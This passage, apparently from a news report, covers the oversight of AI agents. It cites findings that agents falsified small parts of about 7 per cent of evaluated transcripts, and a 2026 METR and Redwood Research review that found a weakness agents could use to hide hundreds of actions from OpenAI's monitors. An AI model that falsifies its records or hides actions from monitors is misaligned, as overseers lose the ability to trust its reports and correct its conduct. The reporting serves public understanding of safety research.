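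The agents' own records were not entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In a separate 2026 review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Even a later search of the logs, like the one that uncovered the Medicare intrusion, might not find actions hidden in this way.
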